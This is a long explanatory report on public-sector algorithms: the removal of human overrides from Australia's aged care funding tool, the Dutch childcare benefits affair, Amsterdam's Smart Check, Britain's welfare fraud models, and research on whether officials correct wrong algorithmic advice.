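Suppose the woman who lives alone falls mostly at night, and the form has no box for this. The assessor can describe the falls in a free-text field, but the algorithm doesn't use those fields. Julia Atkinson, a senior official in charge of home support operations, told the senators that the notes still help the assessor write a support plan. The notes can therefore influence how the woman spends her budget, but not its size.

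The department insists that the tool is a rules-based algorithm, not artificial intelligence, Aged Care Insite reports. That is fair in that the same answers should always produce the same level. But an official wrote in an internal email in October 2025 that the Aged Care Rules 2025 set out only the first two layers. The rules omit the third, which consists of regression equations, formulas that give each factor a weight. Unlike the mother in Lyon, who could add up her 37 points from a public table, an Australian applicant could not have worked out her level from the rules.

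### Who formally decides

In each case, an assessor prepares the decision and a second officer, the assessment delegate, makes it using legal powers delegated by the department. Both generally work for outside organisations. The department awarded these organisations five-year contracts worth $1.5 billion in December 2024, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system*.

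Under section 65 of the Aged Care Act 2024, the delegate approves access to services. Under section 78, she decides the funding level, but she must use the criteria and methods in the rules. According to the department's talking points for the launch, section 81-10 of the rules does not allow her to approve an ongoing level that differs from the algorithm's.

Senator David Pocock, an independent, asked the officials what the delegate was for if she couldn't change the result. Atkinson called her "a point of check and balance". In Atkinson's account, the delegate's decision is to run the algorithm and confirm that the answers accurately represent the person she has assessed, and the algorithm's result is not her decision.

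That is a much smaller decision than the one section 78 appears to give the delegate. She can answer for whether the form correctly records that a man can't climb stairs, but she can't justify how much weight this carries, even though the notice awarding him level 4 goes out under her authority. Elish's worry about blaming the nearest operator applies more strongly to her than to a housing officer in Pittsburgh, who can at least ask colleagues to reconsider a client's priority.

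### How the override disappeared

Assessors could override the tool for much of its development. Work on it began in 2020, and in 2022 Flinders University oversaw a small trial in which assessors interviewed actors playing older people. Atkinson confirmed that the override was available then.

A much larger trial followed in April 2023. Over three months, assessors completed 22,002 assessments of real applicants, mainly to give the department data for refining its classification system. The department has cited the number ever since as a reason to trust the algorithm. In its talking points for November 2025, it cited the 22,000 assessments first when answering how anyone could know that the algorithm would be right once assessors lost their clinical discretion.

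The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the trial data for the department and gave a limited endorsement. It expected the data to be a rich source for analysing funding and policy, provided the department could build a robust model. It mainly considered whether the data were good enough for a system that would run alongside funding assessments in 2024–25 without determining anyone's funding, and it did not examine the model itself. It thought it prudent to run any such system for a period before basing funding on it.

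Taylor Fry also noted that the department might leave the final funding decision to a human, and considered this important in forming its opinion. Its review did not cover whether the system would perform well enough to remove that human. It urged the department to validate the data further and not to rely solely on the review. The review therefore supports using the trial data to build a model, but it does not support making the model's result binding.

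The data also had gaps. Fewer than 3 per cent of participants, or about 660 people, completed the scales for incontinence or depression. Taylor Fry thought most of the others probably didn't meet the criteria, which is reasonable, but weights based on a few hundred people are less certain than they would be if all 22,002 participants had completed the scales. Assessors also rarely used the memory and thinking tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them how important the tests were.

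The government decided in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget to remove the override. Greg Pugh, the official responsible for home support, told the senators this in April 2026 but said only that the decision was "made by government". The decision therefore predated the roughly 200,000 assessments of 2024–25 that the department later cited as further evidence behind the algorithm.

Assessors got the detailed instructions very late. On 19 October 2025, less than two weeks before the launch, an official wrote that some draft instructions "still run into the authority issue". The department blacked out much of the correspondence before releasing it, so it is unclear what the issue was. On 31 October the department issued a new edition of the assessment manual, in which it told assessors not to use the override function to change an ongoing level, for example from 3 to 4.

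Some overrides survived. Whatever the algorithm produces, an assessor may recommend:

- the restorative care pathway, worth about $6,000 over up to 16 weeks and sometimes double that
- the end-of-life pathway, worth about $25,000 over up to 16 weeks, for people with a diagnosis of three months or less to live
- transition care
- residential care, permanent or short-term, if she is not also recommending ongoing home support

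Under these exceptions, an assessor who believes that level 4 is too little to keep a man safe at home can't recommend level 5, but she can recommend a nursing home, which the programme exists to avoid. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) lists flaws in the tool, along with long waits and co-payments, among the settings that are "all too often accelerating decline".

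The override function remained in the software, which prompts assessors for a reason for each override. The department planned to monitor overrides and raise improper ones with the assessment organisations as part of managing their contracts, though it promised to be supportive while everyone adjusted. It made no exception for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander applicants and advised assessors to use culturally appropriate scales instead.

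### The case for taking the choice away

Pugh defended the design by saying that, under the old Home Care Packages programme, people with similar clinical needs got very different results depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Assessors approved 20 to 25 per cent of packages at the highest of the four levels, but up to 60 per cent in some jurisdictions. Unspent package money had also reached $4 billion, which he took as a sign that some people had been given more than they needed.

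The variation between places is the stronger argument. The figures do not account for age or illness, but differences in health would have to be very large to explain all of the variation, and applicants in stricter places had good reason to feel cheated.

The unspent money is weaker evidence, because it can also build up when nobody is available to provide the care. After the government underspent by $1.4 billion in the last financial year, the aged care minister, Sam Rae, blamed providers' limited capacity. The new programme also separately limits how much a person can carry over to $1,000 or 10 per cent of a quarterly budget, whichever is higher. That limit would stop large sums from accumulating even if assessors could override the algorithm.

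The reform also has not made funding consistent for everyone. The department moved existing clients across without reassessing them, which Atkinson said was "not practical". A client who was already at the top level of the old programme has a budget of $65,416 a year, more than level 7 provides. Someone with the same needs who applied after the launch gets whatever the algorithm assigns. Among new applicants, the algorithm gives the same result for the same answers, but two assessors may record different answers for the same person.

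Rae also said that a bill to restore overrides would cost $6 billion to $11 billion and add around five months to waiting times. Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, calls these claims unsubstantiated. If the lower figure were a yearly cost, it would be about $15,400 for each of the 390,000 people with a package, which is more than any step between levels in the table except the last. Spread over four years, it would still be enough to move roughly four in ten of them up a level.

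Yet Rae also said that the tool fails to capture the needs of only a "small number of people". The two claims are compatible only if assessors would often raise the levels of people whom the algorithm had placed correctly. This is possible, because an assessor who spends three hours in someone's home may want to help and doesn't bear the cost. But in St. Louis, the households that caseworkers moved up to a better programme stood to gain more than average, which suggests that some changes to the algorithm's result would be good.

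### What assessors, a designer and the commissioners object to

Some of the criticism concerns how the designers built the tool. Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening* (April 2026) says the best method is to assess many people, record the care they go on to receive and check whether it produces good results. It finds no public evidence that anyone did this. Experts instead used the assessment answers to estimate how much support a person would need. If so, a delegate who disagrees with the algorithm is setting her judgement of one person against the experts' general estimates, and neither has been checked against what happened to people afterwards.

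The same article warns that the error rates of the 11 scales compound when the tool combines them, but independent errors can partly cancel out when a formula adds several measures together. The cut-offs between levels are a more definite problem. A tiny error near the cut-off between levels 7 and 8 can cost someone $20,477 a year, while a larger error in the middle of a level may cost nothing. An assessor with the power to override the result could at least correct cases that fall just below a cut-off.

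Lynda Henderson, one of the tool's designers, told reporters of her "fury" that it had become a prescriptive algorithm. Her role in designing it suggests that she does not oppose standard assessments in general.

In February 2026 Monique Ryan, an independent MP, asked Rae in parliament whether the reforms were "robo aged care". He answered that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input", but front-line workers rejected this claim, according to HelloCare's *Aged Care Minister claims algorithm doesn’t replace assessors* (2026). Rae's statement is literally true, since the assessor supplies all the answers, but assessors could no longer change the level when the answers were right and the level looked wrong.

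In April the Human Rights Commissioner and the Age Discrimination Commissioner called for human oversight, transparency and accessible review, in the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026). Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, said it had more than 150 examples of incorrect results, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. These examples can show that the tool makes mistakes, but not how often. Providers also benefit from larger budgets, since clients spend the money with them.

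The ban on overrides may also shift officers' discretion into how they record answers, where it is harder to see. An assessor who can't change a level 4 to a level 5 can still decide whether a man showers "with difficulty" or "only with help", and after enough interviews she may learn which answers lead to which level. As with the Philadelphia questionnaires, the file would look the same whether she had recorded his condition carefully or adjusted an answer to get him more care. Nobody knows how often this happens. An override with a written reason would be much easier to audit.

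### Reviews and the first concessions

An applicant who disagrees with her level has 28 days to ask the department in writing to reconsider it. By the April hearing, the department had registered around 800 requests for review under the new Act. It had completed 181 reviews and changed the decision in 24, or 13 per cent.

A low rate of changed decisions is ambiguous evidence here that most of the original decisions were sound, because reviewers must also follow section 81-10. They can correct a wrong answer on the form but can't give a different level when all the answers are right. Many applicants also don't know how the algorithm reached their level, so they can't say what was wrong with it. The department could not tell the senators how often delegates had challenged a result.

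Delegates who discovered an error after the decision could request a correction within 42 days. By July 2026 the government had also let them return a completed assessment to the assessor if they found errors. Both measures help someone like household E in the invented town, whose file contained a wrong date, but they would not help household C, because the points table left out the danger it faced.

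The opposition wanted to go further, and in June its aged care spokeswoman, Anne Ruston, introduced a bill to restore overrides. The bill would confine the tool to a supporting role and let assessors record an outcome based on their own professional judgement, according to The Weekly Source (2026). HelloCare (2026) reports that notices would also have to explain how the assessor had used the tool, and that anyone assessed since November 2025 could seek a reassessment.

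The Senate passed the bill on 2 July, with only the governing Labor Party opposed, and it then went to the House of Representatives. On the morning of the vote, Rae promised a narrower alternative. A delegate could escalate a case to the System Governor, the Act's title for the head of the department, who could then use discretion. The Australian Greens, who had co-sponsored the bill, objected in *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026) that this would cover only "outlier" cases. In August the Senate also voted to scrap the automated assessments, according to the Greens' *Labor humiliation*, but the vote did not end their use.

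On 6 October, the department published information about the algorithm that sets funding levels. On 16 October, the government announced a new route for reviewing results in exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open in January 2027.

### The Ombudsman's report

Iain Anderson, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, investigates complaints about federal agencies. In a report published on 26 October 2026, he found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, and he made ten recommendations. He wrote that a reasonable person would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent", according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*.

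According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), Anderson did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how many people had received a wrong one. His findings concern the law, the explanations and the department's supervision. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) reports that one family complained to him that their mother, who has a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of 10 to 11 months. Her case is alarming, but a single case can't show whether the algorithm usually gives people with such diseases the wrong priority.

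The report undercuts the department's main defence of the evidence behind the tool, which relied on the 22,000 trial assessments and the 200,000 from 2024–25. Anderson replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair* reports that he found the department had held no meaningful consultation on the current model and that its public statements had given the opposite impression.

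He also said officials had set up a legal framework without understanding "key components" of it, and might still not understand them, Orange City Life reports. The emails from October 2025 make this believable, since officials were still working out the guidance on overrides less than two weeks before the rules took effect.

Anderson also called the tool a "technological black box". A year earlier, a department official had written in an email that it was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could scrutinise it. Both descriptions can be right, because an expert who has the equations can follow the calculation, but applicants and their advocates did not have them. Anderson welcomed the information published on 6 October but said it was not yet clear whether outsiders could use it to reproduce a result. Reproducibility is a sensible standard, because applicants who can't recalculate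 their level can't tell whether a result they dispute comes from a wrong answer on the form or from a weight they disagree with.

Another finding was that the department had not checked that all assessors held the clinical qualifications it required, and had not enforced the quality controls in its contracts. If some assessors are unqualified, both their answers and their overrides may be unreliable. A new power to override results would therefore have to come with the better supervision that Anderson also recommended.

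Anderson's main recommendation was to change the law so that delegates could substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests. He also wanted an independent clinical evaluation, a full review of the legislation and the rules behind the algorithm, clearer information about how to seek a review, and stronger audits. The department only "noted" the recommendation on overrides and pointed to its escalation process for complex cases. Anderson doubted that the route announced in July would be enough.

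### How close this is to Robodebt

The report revived comparisons with Robodebt, an automated scheme that wrongly calculated welfare debts, often by spreading a person's yearly income evenly across the year. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, later investigated the scheme. Ruston accused the government of ignoring the lessons of Robodebt.

Robodebt sent out debt notices without human involvement in individual cases, whereas an assessor interviews every applicant for home care. Robodebt also demanded money that people did not owe. The new tool determines how much help people get, and the law requires delegates to use its result, so a delegate who applies it correctly is acting within the rules even if the level of help is far too low. A court may therefore find less to correct than it did with Robodebt.

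The similarity is that results are hard to question. Anderson found that the department had not complied with two of the royal commission's recommendations. The first was to provide a path to review and plain-language explanations, and to publish the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions. The second was to have a body monitor and audit such decisions. Officials knew about the first recommendation before the launch, since the email about the black box was a response to it.

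### Who should hold the override

In November 2026 a Senate committee issued an interim report with 19 recommendations. It called for an immediate law change to let clinicians override the algorithms, and for a review of what older people pay towards their services, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). Senators argued that the tools frequently underestimate need. The committee heard many complaints about this, but complaints come mostly from people who got too little, so they can't show how common the problem is.

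The current proposals differ on who could override the result. Ruston's bill gives that power to the assessor, and the committee similarly wants human intervention at the point of assessment. Anderson would give it to the delegate, while the government's July plan reserves it for the head of the department.

The assessor knows the applicant best but also has the strongest reason to be generous, and if every assessor could freely override the algorithm, the differences between places that Pugh described might return. The head of the department could treat similar cases alike but would see only the few that delegates sent up, probably after a delay too long for a person with a fast-moving disease. The delegate is a reasonable middle choice, because she already holds the legal power to decide the level and can compare one assessor's cases with another's. She would need to give written reasons,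 and the department would need to check them for patterns. An override that can only raise the level would also need a limit or more money, since each higher package leaves less for people in the queue.

The government has commissioned an independent review of how the tool sets funding levels and priorities, and expects to publish it in the first half of 2027. To find out how often the algorithm is wrong, the reviewers would need to have clinicians assess a sample of applicants without seeing its results, and then follow those applicants to learn whether the care was enough. The Senate committee has extended its inquiry until November 2027, and Labor's senators are withholding further comment until the final report.

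## Benefit claims selected for checking in the Netherlands and Britain

Welfare offices also use scores to choose whose claims an officer should check for mistakes or fraud. A score can determine who has to find old bank statements, let an investigator into their home or wait for money, though it doesn't decide anyone's benefit. People selected for a check may never learn that a model selected them, whereas applicants for Australian home care at least get a notice with a funding level on it.

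### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Dutch parents can get an allowance towards the cost of childcare. The tax administration pays it in advance and works out the final entitlement later, so a parent who fails a check may have to repay money she has already spent.

From 2013 the Dutch tax administration used a risk classification model trained on applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect. The model scored applications by how likely they were to be incorrect, and officials examined the highest-scoring ones by hand. O'Sullivan (2026) writes in *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality* that the government presented the system as an objective replacement for officials' discretion. In the scandal that followed, tens of thousands of families were falsely accused of fraud.

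O'Sullivan also writes that the system penalised dual nationality, but the Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the model used whether an applicant was Dutch as a risk indicator. Separately, the administration had kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities without needing them, and had used nationality in its search for organised fraud. The authority found all three practices unlawful.

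Amnesty International reported in 2021 that a Dutch official who received a high-scoring file got no information about why the score was high. The official could search the whole file for something wrong, but could not see that it had been selected partly because the claimant was not Dutch, and so had no way to discount that.

Much of the financial ruin had other causes. The administration, backed by the highest administrative court, interpreted the law to mean that a parent who could not prove she had paid her full share of the childcare bill lost the whole allowance. A mother who had received €10,000 and could not document €300 of her own contribution would have to repay all of it. The court abandoned this interpretation only in October 2019.

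Officials also treated families as suspects without using any score. In 2014, after a fraud team began to suspect a childminding agency in Eindhoven, the administration stopped the allowances of about 300 parents who used it. Staff also attributed many debts to intent or gross negligence, which barred the parents from an ordinary repayment plan.

Under a milder recovery law, a high score would often have led only to a tiresome check and a small bill. Even without the model, the harsh law would have ruined parents whom the fraud team picked. The model sent more foreign parents' claims to officials who didn't know why those claims had been selected.

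Institutions and ministers bore most of the consequences. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it criticised the cabinet, the civil service, parliament and the courts. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, though an election was already due in March and Mark Rutte remained prime minister afterwards. In December 2021 the data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for its use of nationality. Prosecutors declined to bring a criminal case.

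In Bovens's terms, these forums mostly held either the organisation as a whole or the people at the top to account. That was fair to officials who had received a score without a reason, but lenient to anyone who had knowingly treated hundreds of parents as suspects because of the agency they used.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam set out to build a fairer and easier-to-understand model, Smart Check, to pick out welfare applications that deserved a closer look. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find more errors among those it did investigate. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, asked for the documents in January 2023 and got them at once. It spent eight months testing the model and published the results in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

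The model used 15 facts about an applicant, including details of their housing, income, assets and earlier benefits, but not their gender or nationality. It was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate contribution from each fact, so a person can see what raised or lowered a score. An application that scored above 0.56 got the label "investigation-worthy".

According to *Researchworthiness*, the Municipality of Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch algorithm register, an enforcement officer then checked whether the application deserved an investigation. If it did, a second enforcement officer investigated and gave advice, and a third officer, from the income department, decided on the benefit. Income staff could also send an unlabelled application to enforcement, so officers could override the model in both directions.

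The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse gives these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
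| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged people without Dutch nationality by the first three measures, but Dutch people by the last, because flags on Dutch applicants were more often mistaken. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That choice is sensible if the investigation itself does harm, and Amsterdam's investigators could demand bank statements, summon people to meetings and visit their homes.

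The figures imply that about 47 per cent of the Dutch applicants and 60 per cent of the others counted as worth investigating. When groups differ like this, an imperfect model cannot equalise all the measures of bias. A more accurate model can still improve several at once, so Lighthouse overstates the problem when it says that reducing bias by one measure always increases it by another. The difference between the groups may be partly an artefact, because the training labels came from past investigations and the city admitted that they were open to subjective interpretation.

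To correct the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. Among the other cases, it did the reverse. Before the change, the model wrongly flagged applicants with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as those with Western nationalities, and afterwards the rates were nearly equal. But the model already treated full-time parents and other applicants unequally, and that gap grew.

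The city then used the model on all incoming applications for about three months in mid-2023 (April to July according to the register, June to August according to Lighthouse). The bias reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. The number of investigations rose, but the chance that an investigation found something barely changed.

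Part of this came from the training data. More than half of the training cases were labelled investigation-worthy, but the city's staff had flagged only about 7 per cent of people in the ordinary process, so a threshold of 0.56 probably caught too many. Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of investigations but would not have explained why the bias had reversed. The model also completely replaced screening by staff during the pilot, so the city had no current human results to compare it with.

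Lighthouse Reports says the city announced in late November 2023 that it would shelve the pilot, though another of its pages, *The Limits of Ethical AI*, dates the end of the whole project to the autumn of 2024. The city deserves credit for testing the model on real cases and stopping when it failed, but it has been less candid in its public register. The Smart Check entry, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use without explaining why, and still describes it as better than staff at spotting applications worth investigating and fairer on almost every sensitive characteristic.

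### What the explanation gave the officer

According to the register, Smart Check showed which data had led to a label. In a simplified, invented case, an applicant starts from 0.40. Her housing situation adds 0.12, an earlier benefit adds 0.09 and her income subtracts 0.02, for a total of 0.59. The officer can see that her housing situation raised the total most and check it first. If the record has the wrong address, or she is staying with her sister for a month, the officer can clear her quickly. The Dutch official with an unexplained childcare file could not see which data to check first.

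The explanation could not show whether the 0.12 was justified. That number came from what earlier officers had treated as suspicious, and it would look equally reasonable whether they had been right or prejudiced. The officer also could not tell from single files that the model wrongly flagged women more often than men, because the pattern appeared only when the city added up the results.

An explanation can also make a weak suspicion look well founded, because "housing" sounds like a reason to investigate even when it is only a correlation. The city trained staff and wrote instructions against automation bias, and the pilot's many false alarms suggest that staff were willing to clear people the model had flagged. Neither the register nor Lighthouse reports how often the first officer rejected a label before the investigation began, the figure that would best show whether the explanations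 helped. Controlled experiments have given officials similar explanations.

### Britain's model for Universal Credit advances

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) deliberately tells the officer much less. People who claim Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can ask for a repayable advance to cover bills until their first payment. A predictive model estimates how likely each request is to be fraudulent and refers the riskiest to an officer, who approves or declines them. The officer sees no risk score and isn't told that the model made the referral, according to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an official transparency record from December 2025. The department mixes in cases from a control group so that she can't assume every file is suspect.

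This guards against automation bias better than the Dutch childcare system did, because the officer never receives the tool's advice and so can't defer to it. However, she can still infer something from the referral itself. She will soon learn to distrust referred files if nearly all of them are high-risk, but not if half are ordinary. The department has withheld how widely it uses the tool, so outsiders can't judge how well mixing the files works. The officer also can't tell a claimant why she is looking at his request.

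The department says the model is about three times as good at finding fraud as random selection. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), gives the figure as 2.9 and describes a control sample that combines high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". If this meant half of each, the ratio could not exceed 2, because the high-risk half alone would give the sample at least half the high-risk group's fraud rate. The department must therefore have sampled both groups at the same rate or weighted the results. A request counts as fraudulent when an officer declines it, so if officers wrongly decline a certain kind of request, referring those requests raises the model's measured success rate.

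The department's permanent secretary told MPs that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, through about 7,000 requests that officers rejected (Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*). Advances fraud fell by much more, from an estimated £98–147 million over the first 18 months of online applications to £0–60 million in 2024–25, but the permanent secretary attributed most of the reduction to other controls. The department did not say whether the model had saved more than it cost.

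### Whom the advances model refers

The fairness assessment covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025. It divides each group's referral rate by that of a comparison group, and does the same for the share of referrals that officers confirmed by refusing the advance. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
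| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The figure of 49 is less important than it looks, because people over 66 made up only 0.1 per cent of the data. The result for people aged 55 to 65 is more worrying. The model referred them 2.8 times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and a smaller share of those referrals was correct, so it wrongly referred them more than 2.8 times as often.

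Whether the model was biased against non-UK nationals depends on the measure, as it did in Amsterdam. Officers refused about the same share of the UK and non-UK nationals it referred. But honest non-UK applicants faced more than twice as many needless checks as honest UK applicants, which counts as bias by the measure Amsterdam chose.

The department treats a result as good when both figures are on the same side of 1, so it counts the figures for couples as a success. Yet the model referred couples almost as often as single people, while officers confirmed the referrals of couples only about a quarter as often. A model that accurately reflected how rarely couples' requests were fraudulent would presumably have referred far fewer of them. The department's test compares the direction of the two differences but not their size.

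Age was the only legally protected characteristic the department could test, because too few of the people referred had answered its optional equality questions. Amnesty told MPs that the department may have built a system that nobody can test for discrimination by race or gender. An earlier internal analysis in February 2024 had found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. The department nonetheless concluded in 2025 that concern about discrimination was minimal, and promised to retrain the model.

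The IMA, the watchdog for EU citizens' rights in Britain, reports in *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) that it closed its inquiry in August after seeing classified material from the department which established that the model doesn't use nationality. Amsterdam's model didn't use nationality either, yet it still treated nationalities differently. The IMA's conclusion that EU citizens face no increased risk of disadvantage is therefore hard to accept given the published figures, unless the additional people referred were foreigners from outside the EU or a needless check doesn't count as a disadvantage.

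Most of what is public was released because others pressed for it. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the 2024 analysis through a freedom of information request. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee then found that the department had "not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning", and the department agreed to publish its analysis of bias, according to the Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*. In September 2026 the committee published the *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), about an assessment of the model's effectiveness.

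Trendall reports that the department still withholds details in 17 fields of the transparency record. It says the missing information could help fraudsters, which is plausible for the list of risk factors but less so for the number of people the model refers. Someone refused information under the Freedom of Information Act can complain to a regulator, but Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project points out that people can't do this for a transparency record.

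### Machine learning for Targeted Case Reviews

Advances are a small part of Universal Credit. In 2025–26 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) overpaid £6.7 billion of Universal Credit through fraud and error, or 8.5 per cent of its spending on the benefit, according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026). Its main programme for finding such errors in existing claims is Targeted Case Review, in which an agent asks a claimant for evidence and checks the claim. DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) reports more than a million reviews between 2022 and March 2025. The programme will now run until 2031, and DWP is starting similar reviews of Pension Credit, a benefit for poorer pensioners, according to PublicTechnology's *DWP to extend benefit error review regime* (2025).

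In the autumn of 2026 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) disclosed that it was testing a machine learning model to help choose which claims to review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* quotes the department's assurance that a member of its staff will always decide the selected cases. Some of the agents who review claims work for TP, a contractor formerly called Teleperformance. If the assurance is accurate, a TP agent can only prepare a decision, and a DWP officer has to make it. Dame Sarah Healey, the permanent secretary, said that existing safeguards and equality standards would apply to the trial and that the department would consider alternatives if the model performed poorly.

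Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, asked the department how many claims AI or machine learning models had referred for investigation in each year since 2023, how many of the referrals were upheld, and how the figures differed by protected characteristic. A minister, Lilian Greenwood, replied on 22 October 2026 that the department doesn't use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", according to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). Her answer covered only direct referrals and included none of the figures he asked for.

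Her answer can be literally true. The advances model refers requests for a check before payment, and DWP maintains that claim reviews are not fraud investigations or designed to detect deceit. But the advances model exists to find fraud, and the department had published the model's referral ratios for age in July 2025. An MP relying only on her answer would not have learned that any model was choosing people for checks.

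### A check as a decision in itself

Reviews find a mistake in only about one case in five. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) puts the share of incorrect claims at 20 per cent for 2024–25, lower than the department had expected. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group at York Law School, puts it at 21 per cent. Many mistakes are innocent, so neither figure is a rate of fraud. A review can also find that someone gets too little, as the Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains.

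The lab estimates that the department reviews over a million awards a year. If 21 per cent of reviews find incorrect payments, about 790,000 of every million concern people whose payments are correct. People under review typically have 14 days to supply evidence, which can mean finding documents from years earlier, and they risk losing the benefit if they fail, according to Polish Express' *Inwazyjne kontrole osób na zasiłkach i emerytów. Nowe uprawnienia DWP*. Jed Meers of the lab describes weeks of stress and the threat of losing an income. There is little evidence on how often this happens. *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026), the first empirical study of the programme, draws on interviews with 22 claimants, which can show what a review is like but not how many people suffer badly from one.

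The delay for an advance is usually short. When the model refers a request and an officer approves it, the median wait is one day longer than for a request that no control picks out. The median doesn't show the longest waits, and even a day without money for food matters to someone who needs an advance. Stevens's *Risky business* describes past cases in which the department suspended claimants' benefits for months after flagging them as a high fraud risk, although no officer had decided that they were fraudsters. A senior official later told MPs that the department had stopped pausing claims during such checks, after "feedback from claimants and elected representatives", according to the BBC's *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out*.

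The assurance that staff decide every case therefore answers only part of the objection. It matters a great deal to someone whose payment is in danger, and British data protection law gives weight to meaningful human involvement in decisions, but it doesn't help a woman who spends two weeks collecting papers and then hears that her claim was correct. According to the transparency record for the advances model, claimants can appeal against payment decisions in the usual way, with no separate process for the model. She has no adverse decision to appeal against, and the officer who cleared her did nothing wrong. The people who chose the model, its threshold and the number of reviews should justify the check.

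A good model could reduce this burden. If one million reviews find 210,000 incorrect claims, a model that raised the success rate to 40 per cent would find the same number in 525,000 reviews, and the number of people checked needlessly would fall from 790,000 to 315,000. But the department would have to choose fewer reviews over more savings, and it has told the Treasury and the public to expect billions. Even with fewer checks overall, older people or foreigners could face more of them. The lab warns that earlier tools disproportionately flagged older, disabled and non-UK claimants. The 2025 figures support this for age and nationality, but the model was less likely to refer people who reported an illness, so the claim about disability depends on older evidence.

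The current success rate can't show how well the department chooses cases. The 8.5 per cent of money overpaid can't be compared with the 20 per cent of reviewed claims that were incorrect, because small and large overpayments each count as one incorrect claim. In a trial, the department could also review claims at random, as the advances team does, to measure how much the model improves selection and which claimants it leads officers to check needlessly.

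Selection can have these effects without machine learning. In October 2026 DWP began requiring banks to flag accounts that suggest a claimant has too much in savings or has stayed abroad too long, according to its *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive*. The department stresses that a flag does not indicate wrongdoing. A fixed rule like this is easier to explain than a model's score, and an officer can at least tell a claimant that the question is about her savings.

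The lab wants the department to review each person at most once a year, tell people why it chose them and ask for less paperwork. The department replies that some of the model's criteria must stay confidential. It could keep them confidential and still meet much of the lab's request by telling a claimant which part of her claim is in question and asking only for evidence about that part. A woman whose rent looks wrong would then send her tenancy agreement instead of four months of bank statements, and the officer would have a narrower question to answer.

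## Experiments on whether officials correct wrong advice

Britain's welfare department hides its model's risk score from officers in case they defer to it. Critics of Australia's aged care tool want officers to have an override so that they can correct its mistakes. Researchers have tested how officials and other decision-makers respond to algorithmic advice, and they distinguish several kinds of error. Automation bias can make an officer act on a false alarm, or miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, in which people ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes, even when it is right. Selective adherence means following a machine's advice more readily when it matches one's existing beliefs about a group.

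An officer who overrides a lot of advice may still correct few mistakes, so the important question is whether she rejects wrong advice more often than right advice. Several of the best-known experiments do not measure this.

### A low score and a good report

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) describes three online experiments in the Netherlands. Participants imagined that they sat on a school board and had to choose which of three new teachers would lose her job. For each teacher, they saw a personnel officer's short written assessment and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted her future performance. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written assessment, so participants had to decide which to believe. About half learned that the score came from an algorithm, and the rest that it came from human consultants.

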